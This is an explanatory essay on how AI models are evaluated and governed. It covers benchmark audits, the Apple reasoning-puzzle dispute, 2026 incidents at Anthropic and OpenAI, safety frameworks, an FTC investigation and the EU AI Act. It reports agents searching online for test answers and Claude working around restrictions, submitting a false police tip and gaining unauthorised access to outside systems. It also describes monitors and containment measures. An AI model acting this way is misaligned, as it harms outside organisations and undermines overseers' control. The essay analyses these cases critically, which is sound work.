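Academics also audit other people's tests. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Shivalika Singh and colleagues at the specialist lab Cohere and several universities examined the public ranking based on human votes. They found that Meta had tried 27 private versions of its models there before releasing Llama 4. Each score is partly luck, so a company that publishes only its best score is likely to make its model look better than it is. If 27 versions were equally good and their scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points, the top score would be about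 20 points too high. Some of Meta's versions were probably better than others, so luck may not explain all of its gain. Some of the auditors had a stake in the outcome, because Cohere also competes in the ranking.

Testers' access to records can matter more than their ability to build a system. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined a commercial program that American hospitals used to select patients for extra care. They had its predictions, the data behind them and the patients' later health. At the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients, because the program predicted future medical costs and the health system had spent less on Black patients with the same needs. Correcting the gap would have raised the share of Black patients selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. Someone who could only query the program would not have seen that it was predicting costs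 rather than health needs.

Auditors of today's chatbots rarely get records like these, and the companies' terms of service can forbid them to look for failures. In the 2024 paper *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Shayne Longpre and colleagues warned that researchers who tested for dangerous answers could lose their accounts or face legal action. They asked companies to promise not to punish good-faith research, and more than 350 people signed an accompanying letter. Some companies offer researchers special access, but they choose which researchers get it.

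Cost is another obstacle, especially for agents, which may call a model hundreds of times per task. In 2025, a Princeton-led group spent about $40,000 running nine models on nine tests, a total of 21,730 attempts. Most academics could not afford that, though it would be negligible for a lab. Reading the logs was at least as informative as the scores, and revealed that some agents had searched for the test's answers online instead of solving the problems.

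Companies also withdraw models that researchers still need. In March 2023 OpenAI announced that it would end access to its Codex programming models in three days. About a hundred papers had used them, and nobody could have repeated those experiments without the models. After complaints, OpenAI kept Codex available to researchers.

The lack of training code limits what even a well-funded evaluator can establish. Developers kept this code private for 84% of the notable models of 2025, by Stanford HAI's count. Training code can show what a developer rewarded, which is hard to infer from a model's weights or answers. For example, METR relied partly on the companies' statements that they had not deliberately trained agents' reasoning to look legible when it concluded that monitors could usefully read that reasoning. If the companies had trained it that way, the reasoning could look clear without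 reflecting how the model reached its answers. Someone with the training code and data could check the statements directly.

The 84% figure covers only public release. A developer can show its code to METR or a government institute without publishing it, and may prefer this if it has something to protect. But readers of the evaluation then have to trust the evaluator, as they do when evidence is redacted.

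### Apple's puzzles and the claim that only builders can judge

Some people think that only a company with a leading model is qualified to criticise one. Apple's researchers published *The Illusion of Thinking* in June 2025, three months after the company delayed its new Siri, and many readers dismissed the paper as the complaint of a company that had fallen behind. Two of the researchers, Iman Mirzadeh and Keivan Alizadeh, had earlier worked out how to run a language model from a computer's flash memory.

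Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues tested reasoning models against ordinary versions of similar models. They used puzzles because they could make a puzzle harder in small steps, check every move with a program, and rely less on questions that the models might have seen in training. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, moving one disc at a time and never placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* discs takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 moves, so each extra disc roughly doubles the work.

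The ordinary models did at least as well as the reasoning models on easy puzzles. The reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty, and both kinds failed completely on the hardest. Accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi fell to about zero by ten discs. As the puzzles neared the difficulty at which the reasoning models failed, those models also began to write less working, although they had room for more. Giving them the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi barely helped. The researchers concluded that the models had basic limits in exact, general reasoning.

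Alex Lawsen, who worked for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. He wrote it with help from Claude, which he listed as a co-author. Although he later said that it had begun as a joke and contained errors, some of its objections were serious.

Lawsen pointed out that the models could not have written out the longest solutions. At about ten tokens per move, a 15-disc puzzle needs some 330,000 tokens, and Apple had allowed 64,000. This objection is correct for 13 discs or more. But the models were already failing at ten discs, which take 1,023 moves, or about 10,000 tokens, so the limit does not explain why the failures started where they did.

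His objection to another puzzle, River Crossing, was more damaging. In it, pairs of people must cross a river in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. The version Apple used has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, but the researchers counted the models' failure to find one as an error. Those results should be thrown out, which leaves the smaller versions, including one with an 11-move solution on which a model went wrong after about four moves.

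Lawsen also asked models to write a short program that would print the solution for 15 discs, and they did so correctly. This shows that they knew the method, which is in many textbooks. Apple's experiment tested whether they could follow a method for hundreds of steps without a mistake, which is a different ability from knowing it.

A more basic problem is how to interpret the sudden collapse. Suppose that a model makes each move correctly with probability *q* and that mistakes are independent. Its chance of a perfect solution is

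$$P(n)=q^{\,2^n-1}$$

With *q* = 0.995, the chance is 53% for seven discs, 28% for eight and 0.6% for ten. A small, constant error rate can therefore look like a sudden loss of reasoning ability. But such an error rate doesn't explain why the models wrote shorter reasoning for the hardest puzzles, so the objection weakens the Apple researchers' finding about accuracy more than their finding about effort.

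Later experiments supported parts of both sides. In July 2025, Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues in Spain let models solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, which removed the length limit. The models still struggled at around eight discs. But when the group used only solvable versions of River Crossing, the models solved puzzles with more than 100 pairs. That November, researchers at the IT services company Cognizant and their colleagues solved a 20-disc tower, which takes over a million moves, without an error. Accumulating mistakes had been a real weakness, which they overcame by giving each move to a fresh copy of a small model and having several copies vote.

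None of these objections depends on whether Apple had a leading model. Apple's interest in belittling rivals was a good reason to check how its researchers had chosen and scored the puzzles, and people who checked found the unsolvable ones. But anyone could run the same puzzles on the same commercial models, so nobody had to take Apple's word for the results. The people who corrected the paper hadn't built a frontier model either, so anyone who rejected Apple's findings for that reason would have had to reject Lawsen's objections too.

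OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, which built the models, could each have checked whether their training had discouraged very long answers. That might explain why the models wrote less when the puzzles got harder. Apple's researchers could see only the models' output, and for OpenAI's o3-mini they could not see all of the reasoning. They therefore based their close analysis of the reasoning on models from Anthropic and DeepSeek, where it was visible.

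## Incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026: who noticed and who answered

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed that their models had acted on other organisations' systems in ways nobody had asked for. For most of these incidents, the public knows only what the developer chose to publish. People who doubted Apple's puzzle results could rerun the puzzles, but they can't rerun an accident that happened during a company's own tests, because the records of what the model did are on the company's computers.

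### A false tip about a murder

In July 2026 Anthropic was testing Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model about nine months old, by having it invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site that collects information about unsolved murders. Claude filled in and submitted the page's form as if it were a witness. It wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description in the area" and left the name and contact fields blank, according to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026).

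| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 18 July | Claude submits the tip |
| 28 September | Anthropic discovers it |
| 7 October | Anthropic tells the police |
| 9 October | Anthropic publishes a report on this and similar cases |

The first two dates come from Landymore (2026), *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*, and the third from CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. Landymore dates the call to the police a day later than CBS News does.

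The police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them. They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The department still called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. The delay was 81 days, and for the first 72 Anthropic didn't know about the tip either. Better monitoring could therefore have shortened the delay much more than a stricter reporting rule, which could have saved nine days at most.

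Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the cases into four kinds. Claude submitted forms it should not have, ran commands on an outside server, reached data behind a fee or an access control, and got around limits on one of its own tools. Anthropic attributes most of this to what it calls persistence, meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't finish a task. Some of the websites involved belonged to federal, state and local agencies in the United States. Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each agency.

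Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact". It had good reason to withhold most of the organisations' names, since they had asked it to and naming them could have exposed weaknesses in their systems. But the report also omits the number of incidents, the number of records reviewed and the share of test runs affected, as Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*. Publishing those figures would not have exposed anyone, and without them a reader can't tell whether such behaviour happens once in a thousand runs or once in ten million.

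Anthropic has switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its new monitoring tool is reliable. It is also changing how it trains Claude. The tool blocked every case in the report, but this is weak evidence about future cases because Anthropic already knew about these ones. According to 박정환's Korean summary of the report, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), clearer test instructions might also have prevented some failures. Anthropic accepts that clearer instructions are only a partial remedy, since its customers give Claude vague instructions every day.

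### Searching 481 million records

Anthropic found most of these cases in a review that began in July, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts (records of everything a model wrote and did) from cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet connection, but a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the tests connected, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

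Staff found the fourth incident while preparing material for METR. It dated from January, so it had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

Finding all four again is reassuring, but four is a small number. Suppose that the search catches each serious incident with probability *p*, independently of the others. The lowest value of *p* that is reasonably compatible with four successes out of four is

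$$p^4=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx0.47$$

The search could therefore still miss about half of all serious incidents. It could miss an even larger share of unfamiliar kinds of incident, because all four came from tests built by the same partner. Having Claude judge the behaviour of other Claude models is also awkward, but a person reading one transcript a minute would need more than 75 years of full-time work to read all 9.2 million.

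Outsiders noticed a few problems. The UK AI Security Institute and the operator of da.gd, a link-shortening service, each had their own records to check. The institute reported an incident from its own testing of Claude Mythos 5. The operator contacted Anthropic about Claude's use of the service, though Anthropic's staff had already found the behaviour.

Anthropic disclosed another lapse in a risk report, one that nobody outside the company could easily have spotted. From May 2025 to April 2026, its filters against helping people make biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate Claude's answers. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Logging was also off, so even Anthropic lacked some of the records it would need to find out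 what had happened.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI stopped work on unreleased models several times in 2026, each time for a different reason. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes how staff trying a model trained for long tasks saw new kinds of failure that OpenAI's tests had missed, and how OpenAI suspended their access and used the failures to design new tests.

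In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some training after concluding that Astra, then unreleased, posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework, its main set of safety rules. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the framework committed OpenAI to pausing development at that level. This is good evidence that a company's published rules can affect its behaviour even when following them is expensive. However, OpenAI had written the threshold, carried out the assessment and decided when to resume, and it was rewriting the framework at the time.

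The third pause, from 20 September to 1 October, covered training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models. It followed an incident in which a research model gained limited internet access. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI says that after the incident it began training frontier models without live internet access and having its strongest models continually test the barriers meant to contain them. It also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

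OpenAI has introduced safety cases for these decisions. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers might argue that a model can't leave its test environment because it has no outside connection, that a separate monitor would catch an attempt, and that attacks on both safeguards have failed. This shows what the developer is relying on more clearly than a list of test scores does, so a reviewer can look for the weakest step.

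The method comes from older industries, where its record is mixed. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain required offshore operators to submit safety cases to a regulator, which could reject them. A British military Nimrod aircraft also had a safety case, but it caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. An outside adviser also missed the errors. OpenAI's new reviews will be useful only if the reviewers are willing to conclude that a model isn't safe.

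Anthropic had argued in August that its safeguards made a similar pause unnecessary, citing a 186-page risk report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that two weeks later the company disclosed that it had also paused some training and some cybersecurity tests of unreleased models. The two companies therefore differed less in practice than in their public statements.

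### Who can stop a model

Software is the fastest way to stop a single task. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a monitor that blocks a suspicious action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI's central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Such controls would have been much more useful against the false tip than a board vote, which could only have come later.

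People with authority over the business decide whether to stop a training run or a release. Under the 2024 version of Anthropic's safety framework, the chief executive and a designated officer decide whether the safeguards are good enough. At OpenAI, a committee of directors has had authority to delay releases since September 2024, according to Peters in *OpenAI is launching an ‘independent’ safety board*. But most of the 2026 incidents happened in testing, so a committee that first examined a model shortly before its release would have been too late.

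Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the company's board, and its trustees may not directly own company shares. The seven co-founders control 50.1% of the vote on almost all other matters through a single special share. Fortune reported in October that they can give away their other shares without losing this control, but that it ends if, for 90 days, fewer than three of them remain in the company that holds the special share.

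The trust could therefore choose directors who would dismiss the chief executive, even though he is one of the founders. The arrangement's main safety benefit is probably that ordinary shareholders could not force the company to release a model sooner. But the trust has no direct control over models, and trustees who rely on managers for information may not learn of a problem in time. A staff revolt like the one that followed Sam Altman's dismissal from OpenAI could also make it hard for the trust to use its power.

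Microsoft's draft code of conduct for AI models, published in September 2026, ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*. A model must accept being shut down and must fail a task rather than work around a rule, which is nearly the opposite of the persistence Anthropic found in Claude.

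Writing the rule down is much easier than training a model to follow it. Anthropic had already published principles for Claude that prioritized not undermining human oversight, but the incidents still happened. Microsoft had not yet used its draft in training. It plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

### Frameworks at the other companies

The thresholds in safety frameworks typically concern dangerous abilities, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon. In December 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed twelve companies with published frameworks. The same month, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, released grades from a panel of outside experts.

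| Company | Framework and first publication | Overall safety grade, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, 2023 | C+ |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, 2023 | C+ |
| Google | Frontier Safety Framework, 2024 | C |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework, 2025 | D |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework, 2025 | D |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework, 2025 | No grade |
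| Apple | None on METR's list | No grade |

The grades cover more than the frameworks, including how much each company discloses and how it treats current harms. They predate the incidents in this section and Meta's new Muse models, so they are not a ranking for late 2026. The panel relied heavily on published documents, so a company with good private procedures could have scored badly.

Even an exact threshold can be lenient. Under xAI's 2025 framework, a model passed a test of lying if it was dishonest in fewer than half of the cases. Outsiders could check that easily, but a model that lied 49% of the time would pass. Rules about "severe" risks depend more on judgement, so they could be stricter or looser depending on who applies them.

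California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required the largest developers to publish a framework since January 2026. It covers companies with over $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. They must follow the framework they publish, and the state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. By the 6*ND* rule, training Microsoft's MAI Thinking 1 took less than a tenth of the threshold number of operations. Apple doesn't publish the size of its server models, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them exceed the threshold.

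OpenAI wrote a separate document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to meet Californian and European requirements, and OpenAI applies it to models it has released and, in some cases, to models it uses internally. The Californian law also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, generally within 15 days of discovering them. A false tip that hurt nobody would almost certainly not count. Neither would a framework for catastrophic risk have directed much attention to Haiku, a small model already available to the public. (European law has separate duties to report serious incidents.)

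### The developer as its own judge

Anthropic had the instructions for the Philadelphia test, the record of what Claude did, and the means to search for similar cases, while the police had an anonymous message marked as spam. The website's owner could perhaps have improved the form, but only Anthropic could change the test or the model. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the cost of an accident should generally fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. By that standard, Anthropic was responsible for the tip.

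Some people go further and argue that only the developer knows enough to decide what counts as safe. They are partly right, because an outsider who orders a pause without understanding the model may stop harmless work or fail to fix the real problem. A developer can also act within hours, while a regulator may need months to get the records.

But knowing the most about an accident is a poor reason to let a company judge its own responsibility for it. Anthropic and the police agreed on almost all the facts of the false tip. They disagreed about how much it mattered, and the police could form a view on that without millions of transcripts. Anthropic may have been right to call the impact minimal, but it had a commercial interest in doing so, and the people whose website it used had no part in the assessment.

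One argument for letting companies assess themselves is that they have disclosed embarrassing things. The public would probably never have heard about the missing biological-weapons filters otherwise, and companies that expect punishment for every disclosure will disclose less. Aviation partly addresses this problem through confidential reporting. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report mistakes to NASA, which has no power to punish them. A pilot who reports promptly can often avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation, but not for a crime or an accident. The authorities learn about small errors this way without letting pilots judge the serious ones.

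Outside review is another compromise. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) published Anthropic's first report on the risk of misalignment with an internal review and one by METR. In October 2026 METR agreed with a later report's conclusion but called its evidence inadequate. But a reviewer who needs the developer's permission can't insist on seeing records the developer would rather keep private.

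### The Federal Trade Commission asks for the records

The FTC, which can insist on answers, confirmed in early October that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over possible risks to consumers. Curi (2026) first reported, in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, that the agency sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands for documents on 14 October. Each demand was more than 50 pages long and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). The agency reportedly planned to send demands to other AI organisations later.

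Stanciuc (2026) reports in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* that OpenAI promised to "engage constructively". The FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on 26 October, the same day the company was pitching its shares to investors. Curi (2026) adds in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic has warned that the investigation could be costly and could change how it designs its models.

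The FTC is using an old power over unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid, and the practice's benefits don't outweigh that injury. The false tip fits neither definition well, since the police were not buying anything and nobody seems to have suffered a substantial injury. The request for marketing materials suggests a more promising case. If a company advertised safeguards that its staff knew didn't work, the agency could argue that the company had deceived its customers.

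This is a narrow way to govern AI. A company that made no safety promises could be harder to accuse of deception than one that published a detailed framework, so this approach might encourage companies to write vaguer frameworks. The FTC also can't usually fine a company for a first violation of this general rule. It more often obtains an order restricting the company's conduct, and can seek penalties if the company breaks that order.

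Even so, the agency can ask questions that Anthropic's report did not answer, such as how many incidents there were and how many records staff had checked. Executives would have to answer under oath. The investigators will need technical help to judge the answers, because Claude did most of the search that Anthropic relied on.

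## European law: dividing responsibility along the chain from model to user

While the FTC investigates AI companies under a general rule against deception, the European Union adopted a law specifically for AI, the AI Act, in 2024. It gives separate duties to the company that trains a model, the company that builds a product on it and the organisation that uses the product. A second European law, on compensation for defective products, covers software from 9 December 2026.

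### The problem of many hands

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described "the problem of many hands" in government. When many officials contribute to a decision, it is hard to find one who is responsible for the result. AI products have the same problem. A lab that trains a model may not know which hospitals will use it, or for what. The hospital knows its patients but can't see the training data, and the software company between them may know little about the patients or the data.

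Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, imagines a hospital with four AI systems from different vendors. (Apple and Microsoft are among the supporters of the series that published the paper.) One system scores each patient's risk before an operation. An anaesthesia system takes this score into account when suggesting doses, and a monitoring system uses the score to set how readily it raises an alarm on the ward. A bed-management system then uses the monitoring results to help decide who can go home.

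Suppose the vendor of the risk score retrains its system on newer data, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The alarm's vendor had tested the alarm only with the old scores. A patient whose score drops may now get a looser alarm setting and deteriorate unnoticed, although the alarm's vendor has changed nothing. The hospital may not know that the scores have shifted.

The person harmed by an AI system usually knows less about it than anyone else in the chain. Marciniak (2026) argues in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* that workers find it harder to contest an automated decision when the data, documentation and expertise behind it are held by different companies in a chain of contracts. Their employer is still responsible for how it uses the system but may be unable to inspect it.

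### How the AI Act divides the work

The Act distinguishes a general-purpose model from an AI system built on it, such as a chatbot or a recruitment tool. The heaviest duties concern the most capable models (those "with systemic risk" in the Act's terms) and systems for high-risk uses such as hiring, education, law enforcement and medical devices.

| Role | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | Document the model, inform companies that build on it, respect copyright, publish a summary of the training data |
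| Provider of a model with systemic risk | All of the above, and test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft |
| Provider of a high-risk system | Manage risks, check the data, keep technical records and make human oversight possible |
| Deployer of a high-risk system | Follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs |

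Springlex's *Article 25 Responsibilities along the AI value chain* gives the legal definition of a deployer, which excludes personal, non-professional use. Someone who uses AI on a phone for personal advice therefore has none of a deployer's duties.

Not all of the rules apply yet.

| Rules | Start |
|---|---|
| Bans on certain practices | February 2025, with bans on AI-generated child abuse material and non-consensual intimate images added on 2 December 2026 |
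| Duties of model providers | 2 August 2025, with fines possible a year later |
| Telling people that they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, set the two high-risk dates. Without it, the rules for stand-alone systems would have started in August 2026, according to the National Law Review.

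Most of the postponed duties fall on system providers and deployers, so for now the Act mainly binds the companies that develop models. An employer whose AI tool rejects applicants unfairly can still break discrimination or data-protection law, but the Act doesn't yet require the employer to put a competent person in charge of the tool.

### Counting operations

Regulators can't list everything a general-purpose model should be able to do, so they use compute as a rough test. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

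The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations is among the most capable and therefore poses systemic risk. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks and can try to rebut the presumption. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. The current text of *Article 51* on the AI Act Service Desk requires the Commission to change the threshold when technical progress makes this necessary.

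The Commission accepts the 6*ND* rule as an estimate of training compute for many language models. By that rule, GPT-3 was already large enough to count as general-purpose, while DeepSeek-V3 and Microsoft's MAI Thinking 1 did not reach the higher threshold in pretraining. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, at about 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, is well above it. The Commission counts every operation equally, so Nvidia's use of 4-bit numbers in training does not lower its total.

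The count can miss much of the ability a developer gets from elsewhere. A developer that distils a stronger model must count the operations that model used to write private training data, but not the operations used to train the stronger model. A distilled model can therefore come close to the frontier while its official count stays low. The Commission would have to notice this and designate the model on its own initiative.

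### When a customer becomes a provider

A company that adapts someone else's model normally becomes the provider of the new version only if it changes the model significantly. The Commission's indicative test is whether

$$C_{\text{change}}>\frac{C_{\text{original}}}{3}$$

where *C* is the compute used for the change and for the original model. Most adaptations are much smaller. By the 6*ND* rule, fine-tuning a model with 100 billion parameters on a billion tokens takes 6 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations.

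If the company can't find out or estimate the compute used to train a model with systemic risk, the limit is instead a third of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, or about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup>. For a frontier model trained with 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the ordinary limit would be about 1.7 × 10<sup>26</sup>, which is 50 times higher. A lab that keeps its compute secret can therefore make its customers responsible at a much lower level of compute.

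Compute is also a poor measure of how dangerous a change is. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues removed many of GPT-3.5's safeguards by fine-tuning it on ten examples, for less than 20 cents. The Commission could still treat someone who did this as a provider, because a significant change in systemic risk is enough and the compute test is only indicative. But a modifier who checked only the compute threshold would conclude that they had no new duties.

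According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, anyone who becomes a provider by modifying a model needs to document only the changes and the new training data. If the original model posed systemic risk, they must also test for and reduce such risks in their own version.

A separate rule for AI systems depends on their purpose. A company that turns a general chatbot into a tool for ranking job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even if it has done no training. Under the amended text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, the chatbot's original provider must supply technical documents, information about known failure modes and access for testing. It can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. Large developers can easily add this restriction to their standard terms, so the companies that most need help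 may not get it.

### Research and open weights

The Act generally exempts research and testing on a model before it reaches the market, as well as models developed solely for scientific research. The testing exemption doesn't cover tests in "real-world conditions", a term the Act leaves fairly open. Schnurr notes that developers often put unreleased models on public rankings or give selected customers a private preview. Meta's 27 private entries in a ranking before the release of Llama 4 would be hard to classify. If every such test counted as a release, developers would have to meet all the duties for each version, but a very broad exemption would let them avoid those duties by describing a large public service as research.

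Lawyers also disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents of summer 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). The exemption for testing supports the companies, but the Commission considers that a model's life begins with its large pretraining run, and providers must manage systemic risks throughout that life. The Commission's reading seems better for a model that the company later sells, since harm to an outsider is just as real a week before release, though a model that never leaves the lab is a harder case.

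Providers of open-weight models can skip the technical documentation and go without an EU representative only if the licence is truly free, they don't charge for the model, and the model poses no systemic risk. They must still have a copyright policy and summarise their training data. Meta's Llama licence requires very large companies to ask for separate permission, a kind of condition the Commission gives as an example of what disqualifies a licence. The Swiss universities' Apertus probably qualifies, because its licence is permissive and its training run was below the systemic-risk threshold.

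### The revised Product Liability Directive

The AI Act lets authorities punish a company but doesn't compensate anyone. Compensation comes partly from product liability law, which the EU has had since 1985 and updated in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

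The revised directive treats software, including AI, as a product. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, compares an app seller's position to a kettle manufacturer's. The seller can be liable for a faulty update, or for failing to provide a necessary security update while still in control of the software. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside commercial activity.

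The maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the manufacturer of the whole product. A component can be a program, or a digital service that the product needs for one of its functions. This matters for AI because a company several steps away from the customer may have made the part that failed.

The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property and the loss of private data, but not purely financial losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts this with JPMorgan's AI agent, whose losses the bank leaves with the customer. A person whose AI assistant makes a bad investment would have to claim under contract or national negligence rules.

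EU countries have to write the directive into national law. Nicolas (2026) reports in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that Germany's version applies from 9 December and covers apps and data loss. Five days before the deadline, Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament. Until parliament passes one, an injured Austrian can't rely directly on the directive against a private company, though judges must interpret existing law in line with it where they can.

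The new rules on evidence may matter as much as the wider definition of a product. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the defendant refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. A court can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, when technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claimant has shown that it is likely. The defendant can try to rebut each presumption.

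### Bad advice from a phone

Suppose Larch, an invented phone maker, sells a phone in Germany in 2027 with a Larch-branded assistant. Larch developed the assistant's largest model with Rowan, an AI company, and the model runs in Rowan's data centres, much as Apple's largest model runs in Google's. Anna, a customer, asks the assistant whether she can take a cold remedy with her usual painkillers, and it says she can. Both medicines contain paracetamol, and the combined dose damages her liver.

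Before the harm, the duties depend on who was the model's provider.

| How the companies made the model | Provider |
|---|---|
| Rowan developed it on Larch's behalf, and Larch released it under its own name | Larch |
| Rowan supplied its existing model, and Larch adapted it slightly | Rowan |
| Rowan supplied its existing model, and Larch retrained it with more than a third of the original compute | Larch for the new version, Rowan for the original |
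| Larch trained its own model on answers from Rowan's | Larch |

Rowan's engineers might do nearly the same work in the first two cases. Real collaborations often fall between them, and the Commission intends to decide case by case. Rowan would not become the provider just by running the model in its data centres.

Larch is the provider of the assistant in every case, and must make sure Anna knows she is dealing with AI. The high-risk duties probably wouldn't apply even after 2027, because Larch sells a general assistant. If Larch advertised the assistant for choosing treatments, the software would probably be a medical device, and stricter rules would apply. Anna has no duties as a deployer.

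Anna can sue Larch as the manufacturer. She can also sue Rowan if a defect in its model made the assistant defective. If both companies are liable, she can claim the full amount from either one, and they must divide the cost between themselves. Their contract can affect that division but can't reduce what they owe her. If Larch is based outside the EU, she can also sue the company that imported the phone. Rowan has a defence if the defect came from Larch's design, for example because Larch removed a warning that Rowan's model normally gives.

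Larch's best argument may be that advice is not a product. An Austrian newspaper column told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours rather than minutes, and a reader who followed the advice was injured. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The preamble to the revised directive also excludes information, such as the contents of an e-book.

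Anna would reply that she is complaining about a program that worked badly. Her argument seems stronger, because the directive now includes software and an assistant's main function is to produce answers. If every answer were exempt as information, the directive would barely apply to chatbots. But no court has decided this question under the new law.

Even if the assistant is a product, one wrong answer may not make it defective. If it answers 10 million questions about medicines a month and one answer in 100,000 is dangerous, it gives 100 dangerous answers a month. That might still be fewer than people would find by searching the web. Anna could argue that a simple check of the ingredients would have caught the error in her answer. A judge would have to decide whether to assess the assistant on its overall record or on the answer she received.

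Anna may also have trouble proving what the answer was. A court can only order a company to hand over evidence it has, and a system like Apple's Private Cloud Compute answers requests without keeping the data. This protects Anna's privacy, but unless her phone kept the conversation, Larch may have nothing to disclose except its general test results.

A proposed AI Liability Directive would have made it easier to prove claims based on a company's negligence. The Commission published the proposal in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Negligence claims therefore still depend on each country's rules.

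### Can governments check the answers?

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the duties of model providers. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand information, test models and order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model. The Commission can impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum for companies with a turnover above €500 million, including the largest labs.

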